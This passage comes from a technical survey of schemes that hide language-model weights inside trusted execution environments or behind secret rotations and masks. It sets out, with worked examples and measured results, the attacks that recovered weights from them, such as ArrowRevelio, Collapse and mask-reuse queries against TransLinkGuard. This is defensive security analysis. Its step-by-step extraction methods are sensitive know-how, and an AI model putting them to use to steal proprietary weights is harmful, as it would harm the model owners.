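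One of the five schemes, TSQP, also trains the private model to differ from the public checkpoint, as Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning does. This added little protection, and ArrowMatch still reached 1.64 times the baseline, because the owner could not move the weights far from the checkpoint without hurting accuracy. Fine-tuning by LoRA, a popular method that makes only small, structured changes to the weights, gave similar results for all five schemes.

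Some designers still use the same techniques. *MirageNet* (2026) gives the graphics processor damaged versions of an image network's filters, along with shared patches, and the TEE repairs the results with secret coefficients and permutations.

### ArrowCloak turns the columns

Wang's group also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a mask to turn each column away from its public original. To keep the cost down, all the columns in a matrix share one mask direction. If w₁ to wₙ are the private columns, the owner first combines them into a single column with secret coefficients,

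v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ.

Each column then gets its own secret scale pᵢ and its own secret amount qᵢ of the mask,

w′ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

and the owner shuffles the results.

The table gives a small example with three columns. All the kᵢ are 1, so v is (0, 0, 4). The input is x = (1, 1, 1).

| Private column | Scale and mask amount | Released column | Private output | Released output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
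| (2, 1, 1) | 2 and 5 | (4, 2, 22) | 4 | 28 |
| (−1, 1, 2) | 1 and 8 | (−1, 1, 34) | 2 | 34 |
| (−1, −2, 1) | 3 and 4 | (−3, −6, 19) | −2 | 10 |

The TEE only has to multiply the input by v, which gives 4, and can use this number for every column. For the first column it computes (28 − 5 × 4)/2 = 4, which is the right output. The released columns point between 33 and 54 degrees away from the private ones, so comparing directions with a public checkpoint no longer works well.

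On BERT, ViT and GPT-2, the mask left the released columns almost as far from their public originals as random columns would be. ArrowMatch's surrogates were now on average only 1.10 times as accurate as the baseline, although in two of the twelve tests they were about a third more accurate.

The group also measured speed on a desktop computer with Intel's SGX. GPT2-XL took 23.3 seconds per sample entirely inside the TEE, 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak and 4.3 seconds with Slalom, which doesn't protect the weights. Restoring the correct outputs took 41% of ArrowCloak's running time on average across the models, while the graphics processor's calculations took 16%.

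### What the shared mask left behind

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak with an attack called ArrowRevelio, which looks at all the columns of a matrix together and exploits the fact that their masks all lie along the same line. The released columns in the example all lean strongly towards the third axis, which is the direction of v. Without the third coordinate, they are (4, 2), (−1, 1) and (−3, −6). These are parallel to the first two coordinates of the private columns, (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −2), so the directions match again. Shuffling the columns does not prevent this, because they lean the same way in any order.

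In a real model, v is easy to find even though it does not lie along an axis, because it is the sum of hundreds of columns and is much stronger than anything else in the matrix. The mask has to be strong to hide the columns' directions. Liu measured everything else at less than 0.1% of the mask's strength in every layer of the three models they examined, and their estimate of the mask's direction was never off by more than 0.032 degrees.

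The group tested the attack on six model-task combinations and recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden correspondences between public and released columns. The table shows how well the recovered models worked on three of the tasks.

| Model and task | Protected model's accuracy | Recovered model's accuracy | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, photographs | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, film reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
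| GPT-2, film reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The outputs showed 98.35% agreement for a model that outlines growths in medical images. A recovered emoji generator reproduced the main subject of each picture but not every detail.

An attacker needs less to run ArrowRevelio than ArrowMatch, because ArrowRevelio uses no queries or training data. It took about 12 seconds on BERT.

ArrowRevelio also recovers the private update, which the Anchor-Guided Attack on merging defences may not do. It uses the public weights only to work out each column's position, scale and amount of mask. It then removes the mask and scale from the released column, which leaves the changes from fine-tuning in place. The fit has only two unknowns for each column of 768 or more entries, so it can't remove much of the private update.

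But the attacker must have the right checkpoint. When Liu's group used an independently trained GPT-2 model, they recovered only 0.09% of the correspondences, and the resulting model classified film reviews with 51.83% accuracy, about chance. Picking the right checkpoint is easy, because the columns match it clearly and barely match the wrong one. An owner who trains a model from scratch and never publishes a related version would not be exposed to this attack. Wang's group made the same point about the older schemes, which may still be useful when the model has no public relative.

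### Adding more mask directions

An obvious repair is to use several mask directions. If each column gets a secret mixture of r shared columns, the attacker has to ignore r directions and loses whatever the private weights contained along them. Liu's group tried this on BERT, whose hidden state has 768 dimensions. The last column of the table compares the TEE's correction work with doing all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

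| Mask directions | Correspondences recovered | Same answer as protected model | Work in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has only two possible answers, so a recovered model that agrees 48% of the time is no better than guessing. A mask with 512 directions therefore stopped this attack, but it leaves the TEE with as much arithmetic as it would have without the graphics processor. For each token, a mask with r directions takes r multiplications for every row and every column of the matrix, while the full product takes one for every entry. Over BERT's 72 protected matrices, the mask takes r/512 times as many multiplications as the full product. Real running times would depend on the hardware.

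The agreement figures may also make the thicker masks look safer than they are. Even with 512 directions, the attacker knows where nearly every column belongs and can see its component in the other 256 dimensions. ArrowRevelio does no training. An attacker who trained on some labelled examples, as ArrowMatch does, might use this partial knowledge to build a better surrogate. Liu's group didn't test that combination.

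Thin masks can work very well on other kinds of data. *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) studies a user who wants a server to multiply two secret matrices and who draws new masks for every multiplication. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a prime, as in Learning with Errors. If every matrix is equally likely and each entry is 0 or 1, a mask with ten directions leaves the server less than a 50.05% chance of guessing a given entry correctly, however much computing power it has.

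The guarantee depends on the original matrices being unpredictable. Cohen and colleagues show that a released matrix rules out every original that a mask with r directions could not have turned into it. If the masks are chosen as evenly as possible, the release does not change the relative probabilities of the remaining candidates. If the server's prior information leaves only one of them possible, the release reveals the original completely. A public checkpoint brings an attacker close to this case by making nearly all the alternatives implausible. The theorem also does not cover ordinary real-valued weights, for which the size of a mask can reveal the mask.

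### The appeal to Learning with Errors

ArrowCloak's designers did not rely on experiments alone. They argued that recovering the weights amounts to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret from slightly wrong linear equations. If H stands for the whole secret transformation, including the shuffle, then

public weights = released weights × H⁻¹ + (public weights − private weights).

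This looks like the LWE equation b = As + e. The public weights correspond to b, the released weights to A, the inverse of the secret transformation to s, and the changes made by fine-tuning to the errors e. Wang's group proposed multiplying all these numbers by a large power of two, rounding them to whole numbers and keeping the remainders after division by a large prime.

Liu and colleagues found three faults in this argument. The first, already mentioned, is that the reduction goes the wrong way, which is enough on its own to invalidate the claim. The designers rewrote ArrowCloak as LWE instead of showing that breaking ArrowCloak would solve LWE.

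The conversion to whole numbers is also wrong. If each number in 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 is multiplied by 16 and then rounded, the numbers become 8, 4 and 2, but 8 × 4 is 32. The left side has been multiplied by 16 twice and the right side only once. Taking remainders does not fix this, so the whole numbers do not satisfy the equation that the argument needs. The designers would have needed to add a rescaling step and account for the rounding errors it causes.

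The third fault is that LWE needs a uniformly random matrix and independent errors, but in ArrowCloak the released weights and the supposed errors both depend on the private weights. The secret is also more structured than a generic matrix, since it consists of scales, one shared mask and a permutation. ArrowRevelio exploits this structure.

Wang's group had tested one of the conditions by checking that the changes from fine-tuning follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation above about 55 after conversion. The threshold is easy to meet because the designer chooses how much to scale the numbers before rounding. The bell curve is harder to meet, and Liu's group found that most of their models failed that test. All 73 protected layers of BERT passed, as did 39 of 48 in GPT-2, but only 1 of 48 passed in the ViT model for photographs and none of the 256 in two image generators.

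Passing the tests did not protect a model either. ArrowRevelio recovered every correspondence in BERT, the only model that met both conditions in every layer. Liu's group also built an artificial private model by adding bell-curve noise to public ViT weights, and still recovered 99.9% of the correspondences. The tests covered the errors in isolation, whereas the attack used what the released columns have in common.

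*MOSAIC*, a preprint that Chiang, Zingg and colleagues posted in July 2026, had independently criticised the same argument. According to Liu's group, it points out that replacing the changes from fine-tuning with fresh random noise gives results that can be told apart from the real ones. If those changes behaved like the independent errors in LWE, nobody should be able to notice the swap. The criticism concerns the proof and does not include an attack on the weights. According to Cohen and colleagues, MOSAIC's own scheme combines thin masks with additional noise and accepts slightly inexact results.

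### How much of this applies to a full rotation

None of the broken schemes uses a full secret rotation, and neither ArrowMatch nor ArrowRevelio would work against one without modification. If the owner rotates the hidden state, every column that reads from it turns by the same secret rotation and no longer points towards its public original, so ArrowMatch's comparison fails. A rotation also adds nothing to the columns, so ArrowRevelio has no mask to find. These attacks are therefore weaker evidence about a secret rotation than the tests on ConjFormer.

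They do show how an attacker can use a public checkpoint when the disguise has few unknowns compared with the weights. A rotation has many more unknowns than a set of scales and one mask. In 768 dimensions it has 294,528 free parameters, about half the number of entries in a square weight matrix. An attacker who fitted a rotation to a single such matrix might therefore mistake up to half of an evenly spread private update for part of the rotation. But the hidden state's rotation must be the same throughout the network. BERT's 72 protected matrices contain about 85 million weights, almost 300 for each free parameter, which leaves much less room for such a mistake. Separate secrets inside each block would make the fit harder, as they did in ConjFormer.

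Adding a rotation to a thin mask might not remove what the mask leaks. Cohen's group proved that in their setting some leakage remains even if the user also multiplies the masked matrix on both sides by secret invertible matrices, because this multiplication cannot change the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns. The remaining leak is tiny for random matrices, but the theorem does not give its size for a trained network.

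There is little evidence about disguises between these extremes. GroupCover divides the columns into groups and mixes each group with a dense secret matrix. Wang and colleagues say it hides directions, but they left it out of their experiments because it gives the TEE too much work. With k groups, the correction takes about 1/k of the original computation, and k is small.

A rotation that cancels between layers avoids this overhead, but a thief can still use the model unless the TEE also withholds some other part of it.

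## Does changing the secret help?

Several of the schemes in the previous section change their secrets regularly, as Kerckhoffs wished for keys that could be "changed or modified at the will of the correspondents", in Gantmann and Akhawe's translation. An army that loses a key can issue a new one, and the enemy can't use the old key to read later messages.

Weights are different because they stay the same from day to day. An owner who has released a complete set of rotated weights can choose a new rotation for the next release, but the copies already in circulation still work, and anyone who finds the old rotation permanently has the private weights. A running system can change its secret more often. A TEE can disguise the weights differently every few minutes, but an attacker can then record several disguised copies of the same weights.

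### Masks made from ten fixed vectors

A secret can appear to change while the important part of it stays fixed. TransLinkGuard, which Qinfeng Li and colleagues presented in 2024, stores the weights of each layer in a secret order. In most of the layer the secret orders cancel, but the TEE has to shuffle one set of intermediate values before the last feed-forward matrix W can use them. The attacker can see these values before they enter the TEE, so shuffling alone would reveal the order. As in Slalom, the TEE therefore adds a random mask m before sending the values to the graphics processor, and later subtracts mW from the result. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, so a mask that is uniformly random and used only once hides the values completely.

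Single-use masks are slow because the TEE has to compute mW for each one, which takes as much work as the multiplication it was meant to offload. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (February 2026), Abhishek Saini, Haolin Jiang and Hang Liu measured this computation at more than 70 milliseconds per layer for Llama 3 8B, or over two seconds per token.

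The obvious shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors n₁ to n_K when the system starts, along with their products with W. The TEE then draws only new coefficients for each mask:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W).

With K = 10, the work takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer, and its memory use falls from 224 MB to 0.7 MB. In a test on Intel's SGX, the first token of an answer to a 128-token prompt took 3.6 seconds with prepared vectors and 187 seconds with fresh masks, which is too slow for a usable chatbot.

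But all the masks are now mixtures of the same ten vectors, so they lie in a ten-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space. Cryptographers have long warned against reusing masks, because subtracting one message from another with the same mask cancels the mask. In 2017, researchers attacked WPA2, the usual protection for Wi-Fi, by tricking devices into similar reuse.

To see how the attack works, suppose there is only one noise vector and the values have three coordinates. The attacker sends (0, 0, 0) twice and gets back pure noise, (2, 6, 4) and (5, 15, 10). Both are multiples of (1, 3, 2), so the noise in every later reply will be too. The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (3, 9, 7), which is three times (1, 3, 2) plus (0, 0, 1). The secret order therefore moves the first coordinate to third place.

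For Llama 3 8B, recovering the order inside one feed-forward block took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes on a single processor thread. For Llama 3.1 405B, it took 53,258 queries and 101 minutes. At these rates, recovering the order in every layer would take three to four hours for the smaller model and nine or ten days for the larger one. The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

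Using more noise vectors only makes the attack proportionally longer, and a TEE with 128 MB of memory has room for at most 56 per layer. Mixing a random subset of the vectors each time doesn't help, because the masks stay in the same small space. The attack also works without a public checkpoint, so training a model from scratch, which would protect it from ArrowRevelio, would not protect it from this attack.

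Saini's group attacked its own simulation of a TransLinkGuard-like system. The simulation used prepared vectors because the group reasoned that generating fresh masks would be too slow in practice. The experiment shows that this shortcut is unsafe, but not how many deployed systems use it. The attacker must also feed chosen values into the TEE, which could check for suspicious inputs such as repeated zeros. The group concedes that such checks might make the attack harder, though they would not fix the flaw.

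Soter, a system from 2022, does use ten fixed vectors, but to check that the graphics processor calculates correctly. Its TEE mixes the data with test inputs whose correct outputs are already known. The attacker doesn't need to choose any inputs. Two sets of recordings from unrelated requests have only the space of the test vectors in common, so the attacker can find that space, recognise the tests and tamper with everything else. In the simulation, this always worked once each set covered the ten vectors. The attack defeats the check but does not by itself reveal any weights.

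A trusted server could send the device single-use masks with their products already computed, but the model would then depend on a network connection. *Amulet* (2025) avoids reusing masks by having the TEE generate fresh ones before each request arrives, but the TEE still has to do that work.

### Several disguises of the same weights

In TransLinkGuard the disguised weights stay fixed and only the masks on the data vary. Zhou and colleagues, in their paper of September 2026, examine schemes that also change the disguise on the weights. Their four basic transforms are the low-compute disguises from the previous section: a sparse mask S on a few entries, a low-rank mask L built from a few secret columns, the column scales D and a new column order Π. They prove that any affordable combination of the four can be written as

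W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ.

Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one shuffle, two sets of scales to one set, and two low-rank masks to one of slightly higher rank. Adding more of the same transforms therefore keeps a design within the same family. TSQP uses only scales, LoRO uses only a low-rank mask, and ArrowCloak uses every transform in the family except the sparse mask.

ArrowCloak and LoRO change their secrets during use, but an attacker can compare the disguised weights from different releases. Suppose a private column is (2, 1, 1). One release adds a mask along the third axis, which gives (2, 1, 9). The next release multiplies the column by 3 and adds a mask along the first axis, which gives (17, 3, 3). An attacker who knows where the masks lie can read the first two coordinates, 2 and 1, from the earlier release. Neither mask changes the second coordinate, which is 1 in the first release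 and 3 in the next, so the attacker also learns the scale. Dividing the last coordinate of the later release by 3 gives the missing 1, so the two releases together reveal the whole column even though each one completely hides a coordinate.

In Zhou's attack, Collapse, the attacker also has to work out which columns belong together and where the masks lie. The attacker takes a group of columns from each of two releases and counts how many independent directions the two groups span together. The count is lowest when both groups contain the same private columns, and each column that differs adds one. The attacker can match the two releases completely by swapping columns and checking how the count changes. Four matched releases are then enough to find the low-rank masks and remove them.

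The attacker uses a public checkpoint only after these steps, to restore the original order and scales and to locate the sparse mask. The attacker then trains the result on a small set of labelled examples, as ArrowMatch does. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting surrogates.

| Test | LoRO | TSQP | ArrowCloak | No protection | Black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, photographs | 90.4 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 68.4 |
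| BERT, pairs of sentences | 84.9 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, questions and answers | 93.4 | 94.1 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 67.6 |
| Average of ten tests | 90.6 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 62.5 |

The transforms made almost no difference to an attacker who used Collapse. On BERT with all four combined, the attack restored every column to its correct position and reconstructed the low-rank mask almost perfectly. The baselines are probably too low, since one is 51% on a task with two possible answers, but this hardly matters because the surrogates are so close to the unprotected models.

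Zhou and colleagues conclude that "more frequent key rotation can weaken resistance to model extraction". The algebra supports this for masks, but the experiments don't measure it, because none varies the number of releases the attacker sees. TSQP keeps its scales fixed, so its failure isn't evidence about changing keys, and ArrowRevelio had already broken ArrowCloak using a single release. Zhou's group has not tested masks as thick as the one that protected BERT from ArrowRevelio, but such masks face the clearest danger, because a second release with different mask directions could expose some of what the first one hides.

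The sparse mask stayed the same throughout these tests. The paper describes how an attacker might proceed if the owner changed the mask too, but gives no results for that case.

### Mixing the columns in pairs

All four basic transforms keep the private columns separate, so Zhou's group proposes two more that mix them. One replaces each pair of columns with two different combinations of the pair. The other does the same to the rows, so the TEE must disguise the input to match. Each released column combines only two private ones, so the TEE can still undo the mixing quickly. The extended defence took 903 milliseconds for one BERT block, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

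GroupCover also mixes columns, which it groups by similarity. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker might be able to guess the groups from the public checkpoint.

Against the extended defence, the surrogates from Collapse were on average exactly as accurate as the black-box baseline. Results varied considerably across the nine tests. Two surrogates reached only 0.78 times the baseline accuracy, while one reached 1.31 times and another 1.14. An attacker can always use the public checkpoint instead when the disguised weights make the surrogate less accurate. Counting each result below the baseline as equal to it therefore raises the average to about 1.06.

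A more serious limitation is that Zhou's group ran Collapse with the same settings as before and did not adapt it to the new transforms. They acknowledge this and claim no general security for the design. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack that came before it, but the next attack broke it. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows about the mixing, so the design needs to be tested against an attack built to handle it.

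### Parts that no longer fit together

Changing the secret looks more promising when the attacker never sees the whole model at once. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (May 2026), Long and colleagues describe a system in which each participant holds only a few layers. The participants could recover the cost of training by selling access, but only if none of them can copy all the weights. The system therefore assigns each computer at random to one stage, a run of consecutive layers. An attacker with a few computers could still copy every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

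To prevent this, neighbouring stages regularly share a new random matrix T. One stage multiplies its output weights by T, the next multiplies its input weights by T⁻¹, and both then delete T. The running model still gives the same answers, but a stage copied before the change does not work with a neighbour copied after it. In the small network from the first section, an attacker might copy the second layer before the change and the first layer after it. For the input (1, 1), the two together return (−1.4, 2) instead of (3, 10).

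An attacker who wants to join copies from different times needs the product of all the transforms applied at that boundary between those times. A participant sees only the transforms drawn while they hold the stage, which are enough to connect only two consecutive versions. Newcomers must wait for two changes before they receive a stage, so nobody can move between stages fast enough to exploit this.

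Transformers need an extra step, because the hidden state normally has to keep the same rotation throughout the network. Long's group adds a matrix on the path where the old hidden state bypasses the block, so that every boundary can have its own transform. This matrix depends on the transforms on both sides, so a copied stage has to match both its neighbours.

When the secret for Llama 3.2 1B changed every 30 seconds, the transforms added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use. After 10,000 changes, about three and a half days at that rate, perplexity had risen by less than 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, rounding errors eventually made the model unusable. The group solved this by applying every change to a more precise copy of the weights on disk and loading rounded weights from that copy.

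Changing the basis during training is also possible. Three sizes of GPT-2 reached almost exactly the same loss with and without the changes, which added 1.6% to the training time. The group had to use the Muon optimiser instead of the more common Adam family, because Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients for each coordinate, and squaring removes the signs needed to convert that average to a new basis.

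### How likely an attacker is to collect every part

Because the attacker can connect only consecutive versions, they need every stage of a transformer within three successive changes. Let p be the share of the computers they control, R the number of copies of each stage and S the number of stages. Over T changes, Long and colleagues put the chance of success at roughly

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

when 3pR is small.

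Suppose the attacker controls 1% of the computers and the model has 20 stages with five copies of each. If the system reassigned stages at random after every change and used no transforms, the attacker would almost certainly have the whole model within two hours. With the transforms, the chance of this over a full year is less than one in 100 billion. The chance rises sharply with more copies, and the exact version of the formula gives about 13% for 20 copies of each stage. Long's group expects between 3 and 100 copies, so 20 is realistic, although 1% is at the top of its range for the attacker's share. The actual system would keep participants in one stage where possible, which should make the attack less likely to succeed.

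The estimate doesn't cover what a participant could learn from holding the same stage twice. During training, old copies go out of date as the weights change. After training, two copies of a stage contain the same weights in different bases, and Long and colleagues don't analyse what comparing them would reveal.

The researchers tested whether an attacker who had collected mismatched stages could repair the model by training. They took Llama 3.2 1B, treated each layer as a stage and applied inconsistent transforms at every boundary. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad at predicting text as a network with random weights. Reducing its perplexity to 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a new model to the same level, and reducing it to 17 took at least 80%.

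This is a lot of computation for a large model, but the mismatched weights still saved the attacker up to 40% of the training. The test also covers only ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker could instead try to learn only the missing transforms, which contain far fewer unknown numbers than the model, and the experiments do not show how hard that would be. All the tests ran on one machine, and the system assumes that most participants are honest. Long and colleagues also warn that nobody could inspect or disable the weights of such a model, which would rule out some safety checks.

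### When a new secret gives something away

The masks in LoRO and ArrowCloak become weaker when the owner changes them, but a random rotation does not. Suppose an attacker has T₁W, a matrix disguised with one random rotation, and then receives T₂W, the same matrix with another. The second copy is

T₂W = (T₂T₁ᵀ)(T₁W),

which is just the first copy turned by T₂T₁ᵀ. Because the rotations are drawn uniformly and independently, this is a random rotation that has nothing to do with T₁ or W. The attacker could have produced an equally informative copy by turning the first one at random, so the second adds nothing. The same argument works for random shuffles.

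It fails for masks because a new release has only one mask, while adding a mask to the old release gives a matrix with two. The attacker can't make a new release from the old one, so the new release can contain new information. This is why Collapse gets information about the private columns from changes in the low-rank mask. The new column orders only add work to the attack.

An attacker who has copied the weights still has that copy after the rotation changes. If a public checkpoint reveals the copy's basis, later changes can't protect the weights. Each change also adds a small risk, because finding any one of the rotations exposes the same private weights.

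Fresh secrets are much more useful for hiding data that changes. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* protects a user's hidden vectors, while the weights are public. Its TEE mixes each batch of vectors with a new secret matrix, so an attacker first has to work out which recorded vectors were mixed together. If the attacker then recovers a matrix, it exposes only that batch of text.

Long's system gets a similar benefit with fixed weights, but only because each participant holds an incomplete model. When the transforms change, the stages an attacker has already copied no longer work with the ones they still need. A phone or laptop owner who has recorded a full set of disguised weights needs no more stages, so a later change does not affect that copy.

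## Does an attacker need the basis at all?

An attacker who has copied a complete set of rotated weights may not need to find the rotation. The rotated model gives the same answers as the original, so an attacker who only wants those answers can use the copy as it is. The basis matters only for uses that depend on the coordinates of the weights.

| Goal | Does the attacker need the basis? |
|---|---|
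| Run the model | No |
| Train another model to imitate it | No |
| Train it further with dense updates | No, though training may be slower |
| Merge it with a related model | Yes, or another way to align the two |
| Apply an update made for the original weights | Yes, or another way to align the two |
| Adjust selected coordinates | Sometimes |

These answers assume that the attacker has the complete model. If part of it stays inside a TEE, the attacker has trouble even running the model. The attackers who built good surrogates from disguised weights first had to undo much of the disguise.

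An imitator with a complete copy of the model is also better off than one with only black-box access, whatever basis the weights are in. The copy returns a score for every token, and the imitator can query it without fees or limits.

Merging does require matching coordinates, although the Anchor-Guided Attack showed that a free-rider can sometimes align two models well enough without learning the private weights. Ready-made updates also require matching coordinates. People often add the update from one fine-tuned model, called a task vector, to another model. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) explains that this usually assumes both models started from the same weights. An update made for the original weights would therefore do nothing useful if added directly to the rotated ones.

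*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) shows that a fitted rotation can correct a mismatched basis in very small models. Five transformers with about 104,000 weights each learned the same bracket-matching task from different random starts. Without the rotation, reconstructing one model's hidden vectors from another's did worse than always guessing the average. With it, the reconstructions explained at least 96.5% of the variation.

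### A key for cheap editing

In a 2026 report for an MIT course, Choi accepts that anyone can run the released model and proposes that the owner use the secret basis only to control who can edit the model with little effort.

The owner draws a random key k, derives a function-preserving transform g from it, and publishes the rewritten weights θ' = g·θ. An editor who has the key undoes the transform, makes a change Δ in the original coordinates and applies the transform again:

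θ'_edited = g·(g⁻¹·θ' + Δ).

Choi measures the protection with an "edit-forgery game". A challenger picks a model and a key, publishes the rewritten weights and sets an editing task. The attacker must choose an edit from a fixed family, such as all edits that rescale individual coordinates, and stay within a budget, which can limit trained parameters, data or training steps. The attacker wins if the edited model scores above a threshold on the task. The measure of security is the smallest budget needed to reach that threshold without the key, divided by the smallest budget needed with it.

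Choi describes attackers at three levels:

- L0 runs standard editing tools and does not know that the owner has changed the basis.
- L1 knows the method but not the key, and can switch to larger or denser edits.
- L2 tries to recover the basis or get around it, for example by comparing the weights with a public checkpoint.

Kerckhoffs's principle implies that an owner should expect at least L1. This makes the choice of edit family very important, because a release can be secure against one family and give no protection against another. Cryptographers usually limit an attacker's computing power but not the attacker's methods. A result about one family is therefore much weaker than an ordinary security proof, unless the attacker has some reason to stay within that family.

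### The diagonal-edit theorem

Choi's main theorem covers edits that multiply each hidden feature by its own factor. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) introduced IA3, a method of this type that freezes the original weights and learns only vectors of such factors.

In the small network from the first section, the hidden vector for the input (1, 1) was (3, 4). Doubling the first feature and setting the second to zero changes the hidden vector to (6, 0) and the output from (3, 10) to (6, 12). In the released network, the hidden vector for the same input is (−1.4, 4.8). An attacker who doubles its first coordinate and sets the second to zero gets the output (−1.68, −1.12) instead of (6, 12).

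The intended change is the diagonal matrix D with entries 1 and −1, which the editor adds to the identity. With the secret rotation R, the same change in the released coordinates is

RDRᵀ = ((−0.28, 0.96), (0.96, 0.28)).

Most of the edit has moved off the diagonal. An attacker who can only rescale released coordinates does best by copying the diagonal entries, −0.28 and 0.28. This reproduces about 8% of the edit's squared size, a share Choi calls the "capture".

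The theorem gives the average capture over all rotations. If D has d diagonal entries that add up to zero (it is "trace-free") and R is a Haar-random orthogonal matrix, the average is

2/(d + 2).

To see why, let s₁ to s_d be the entries of D. Each diagonal entry of RDRᵀ has the form

s₁x₁² + s₂x₂² + … + s_d x_d²,

where x is a random vector of length one. This is a weighted average of the original entries, with random weights that add up to one. Since the entries add up to zero, they mostly cancel. The average value of x_a⁴ is 3/(d(d + 2)), and for two different coordinates the average of x_a²x_b² is 1/(d(d + 2)). Squaring the weighted average and using these values gives 2/(d(d + 2)) times the squared size of D. There are d diagonal entries, so together they hold 2/(d + 2) of it.

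For a hidden state of width 4,096, the average capture is 2/4,098, or about 0.05%, so the attacker reproduces almost none of the edit despite training as many parameters as the authorised editor.

The entries must add up to zero because a rotation cannot hide a change that affects every feature equally. If an editor wants to switch off half the features, an attacker who weakens every feature by half captures about 50% of the edit by Choi's measure, although the result would hardly be useful. Capture equals the improvement in the edited model's squared error only if the hidden features are uncorrelated with equal variance and the second layer preserves lengths. Otherwise, some directions matter more than others, and 2/(d + 2) may be wrong.

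All this evidence concerns a two-layer linear model. In Choi's simulations with random rotations, the capture matches the formula's prediction. This is a good check on the algebra, but the simulations include no trained transformer.

### Few edits in a transformer are exposed to a full rotation

The 0.05% figure applies only if the rotation mixes all 4,096 coordinates, which a transformer allows only for the hidden state. It could apply to an attacker who adjusts only the gains after each normalisation, since these rescale the hidden state's coordinates. But IA3 rescales keys, values and the intermediate values inside feed-forward blocks, where the owner can do little more than reorder or rescale the coordinates. Either change leaves a diagonal edit diagonal, so the attacker can learn its factors directly.

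The owner can apply a full rotation to the value vectors of a head with width 128, and the average capture would be about 1.5%. For keys, RoPE restricts the secret to separate pairs of coordinates, so d = 2 and the formula gives an average capture of one half. The attacker also captures any change that affects both members of a pair equally. An attacker can therefore make diagonal edits where the basis is least secret.

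Choi also considers edits that affect whole attention heads. If a random rotation mixed H equal blocks of coordinates, an attacker who edited the released blocks separately would capture about 1/H of the change, or 3% with 32 heads. But the heads of a real transformer usually attend to different tokens, so mixing them would change the model's output, as Choi acknowledges. The owner can rotate coordinates within a head and reorder the heads, but an attacker could still edit one head at a time and find the right one by trying each.

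### A rotation does not change an update's rank

A more general limit concerns an update's rank, its number of independent directions. LoRA represents an update as UVᵀ, where U and V each have only r columns, so the update has rank at most r. If the owner has rewritten a weight matrix W as PWN⁻¹, the same update becomes

P(UVᵀ)N⁻¹ = (PU)(N⁻ᵀV)ᵀ,

where N⁻ᵀ is the transpose of N⁻¹. The two new factors have the same number of columns as before. The update therefore has the same rank in the secret basis as in the original one, and an attacker can train it directly without the key.

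In the small network, an edit that doubles only the first feature becomes ((0.36, 0.48), (0.48, 0.64)) in the released coordinates. All four entries are nonzero, but the numbers 0.6 and 0.8 are enough to describe the matrix, because each entry is one of them multiplied by itself or by the other. Choi points out that secret coordinates spread a local edit across the matrix without changing its rank.

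The table applies Choi's parameter counts to a width of 4,096.

| Intended edit | Parameters with the key | Dense edit without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale 8 features | 8 | 65,536 |
| Rescale all 4,096 features | 4,096 | 33.6 million |
| Change 32 separate blocks | 524,288 | 16.8 million |

The ratio is more than 8,000 for the first two edits. (An attacker could halve the 33.6 million by training an ordinary square matrix, because two full-rank factors have twice as many parameters.) But 65,536 parameters are very few by current standards. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the smallest ordinary LoRA update for all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about three million.

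The ratio also exaggerates the difference in computation. Each training step has to run the whole model and work backwards through it, whether the attacker is adjusting eight numbers or 65,536. The difference in data may matter more, since a method with fewer parameters can often learn from fewer examples. *RoSA* (2024) reports that IA3 was competitive on a benchmark for learning from a few examples, but clearly worse than LoRA on three larger tasks. A secret basis might therefore be a real nuisance to an attacker with only a few dozen examples, particularly one who wanted to edit the hidden state.

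Most people who edit models don't restrict themselves to diagonal changes. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* describes LoRA as one of the most popular methods and a good starting point. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and that rank one was enough to match it in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers. Even an L0 attacker who had never heard of secret bases would probably start with an edit that the basis doesn't prevent.

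Choi's theorem also doesn't rule out very small edits in general. It concerns how closely an attacker can reproduce one particular change, but an attacker normally wants a particular behaviour and doesn't care which change produces it. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Adjusting 13 parameters raised its average score on six tests from 40.3 to 50.1, and adjusting 196 raised it to 53.2. Fine-tuning all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2.

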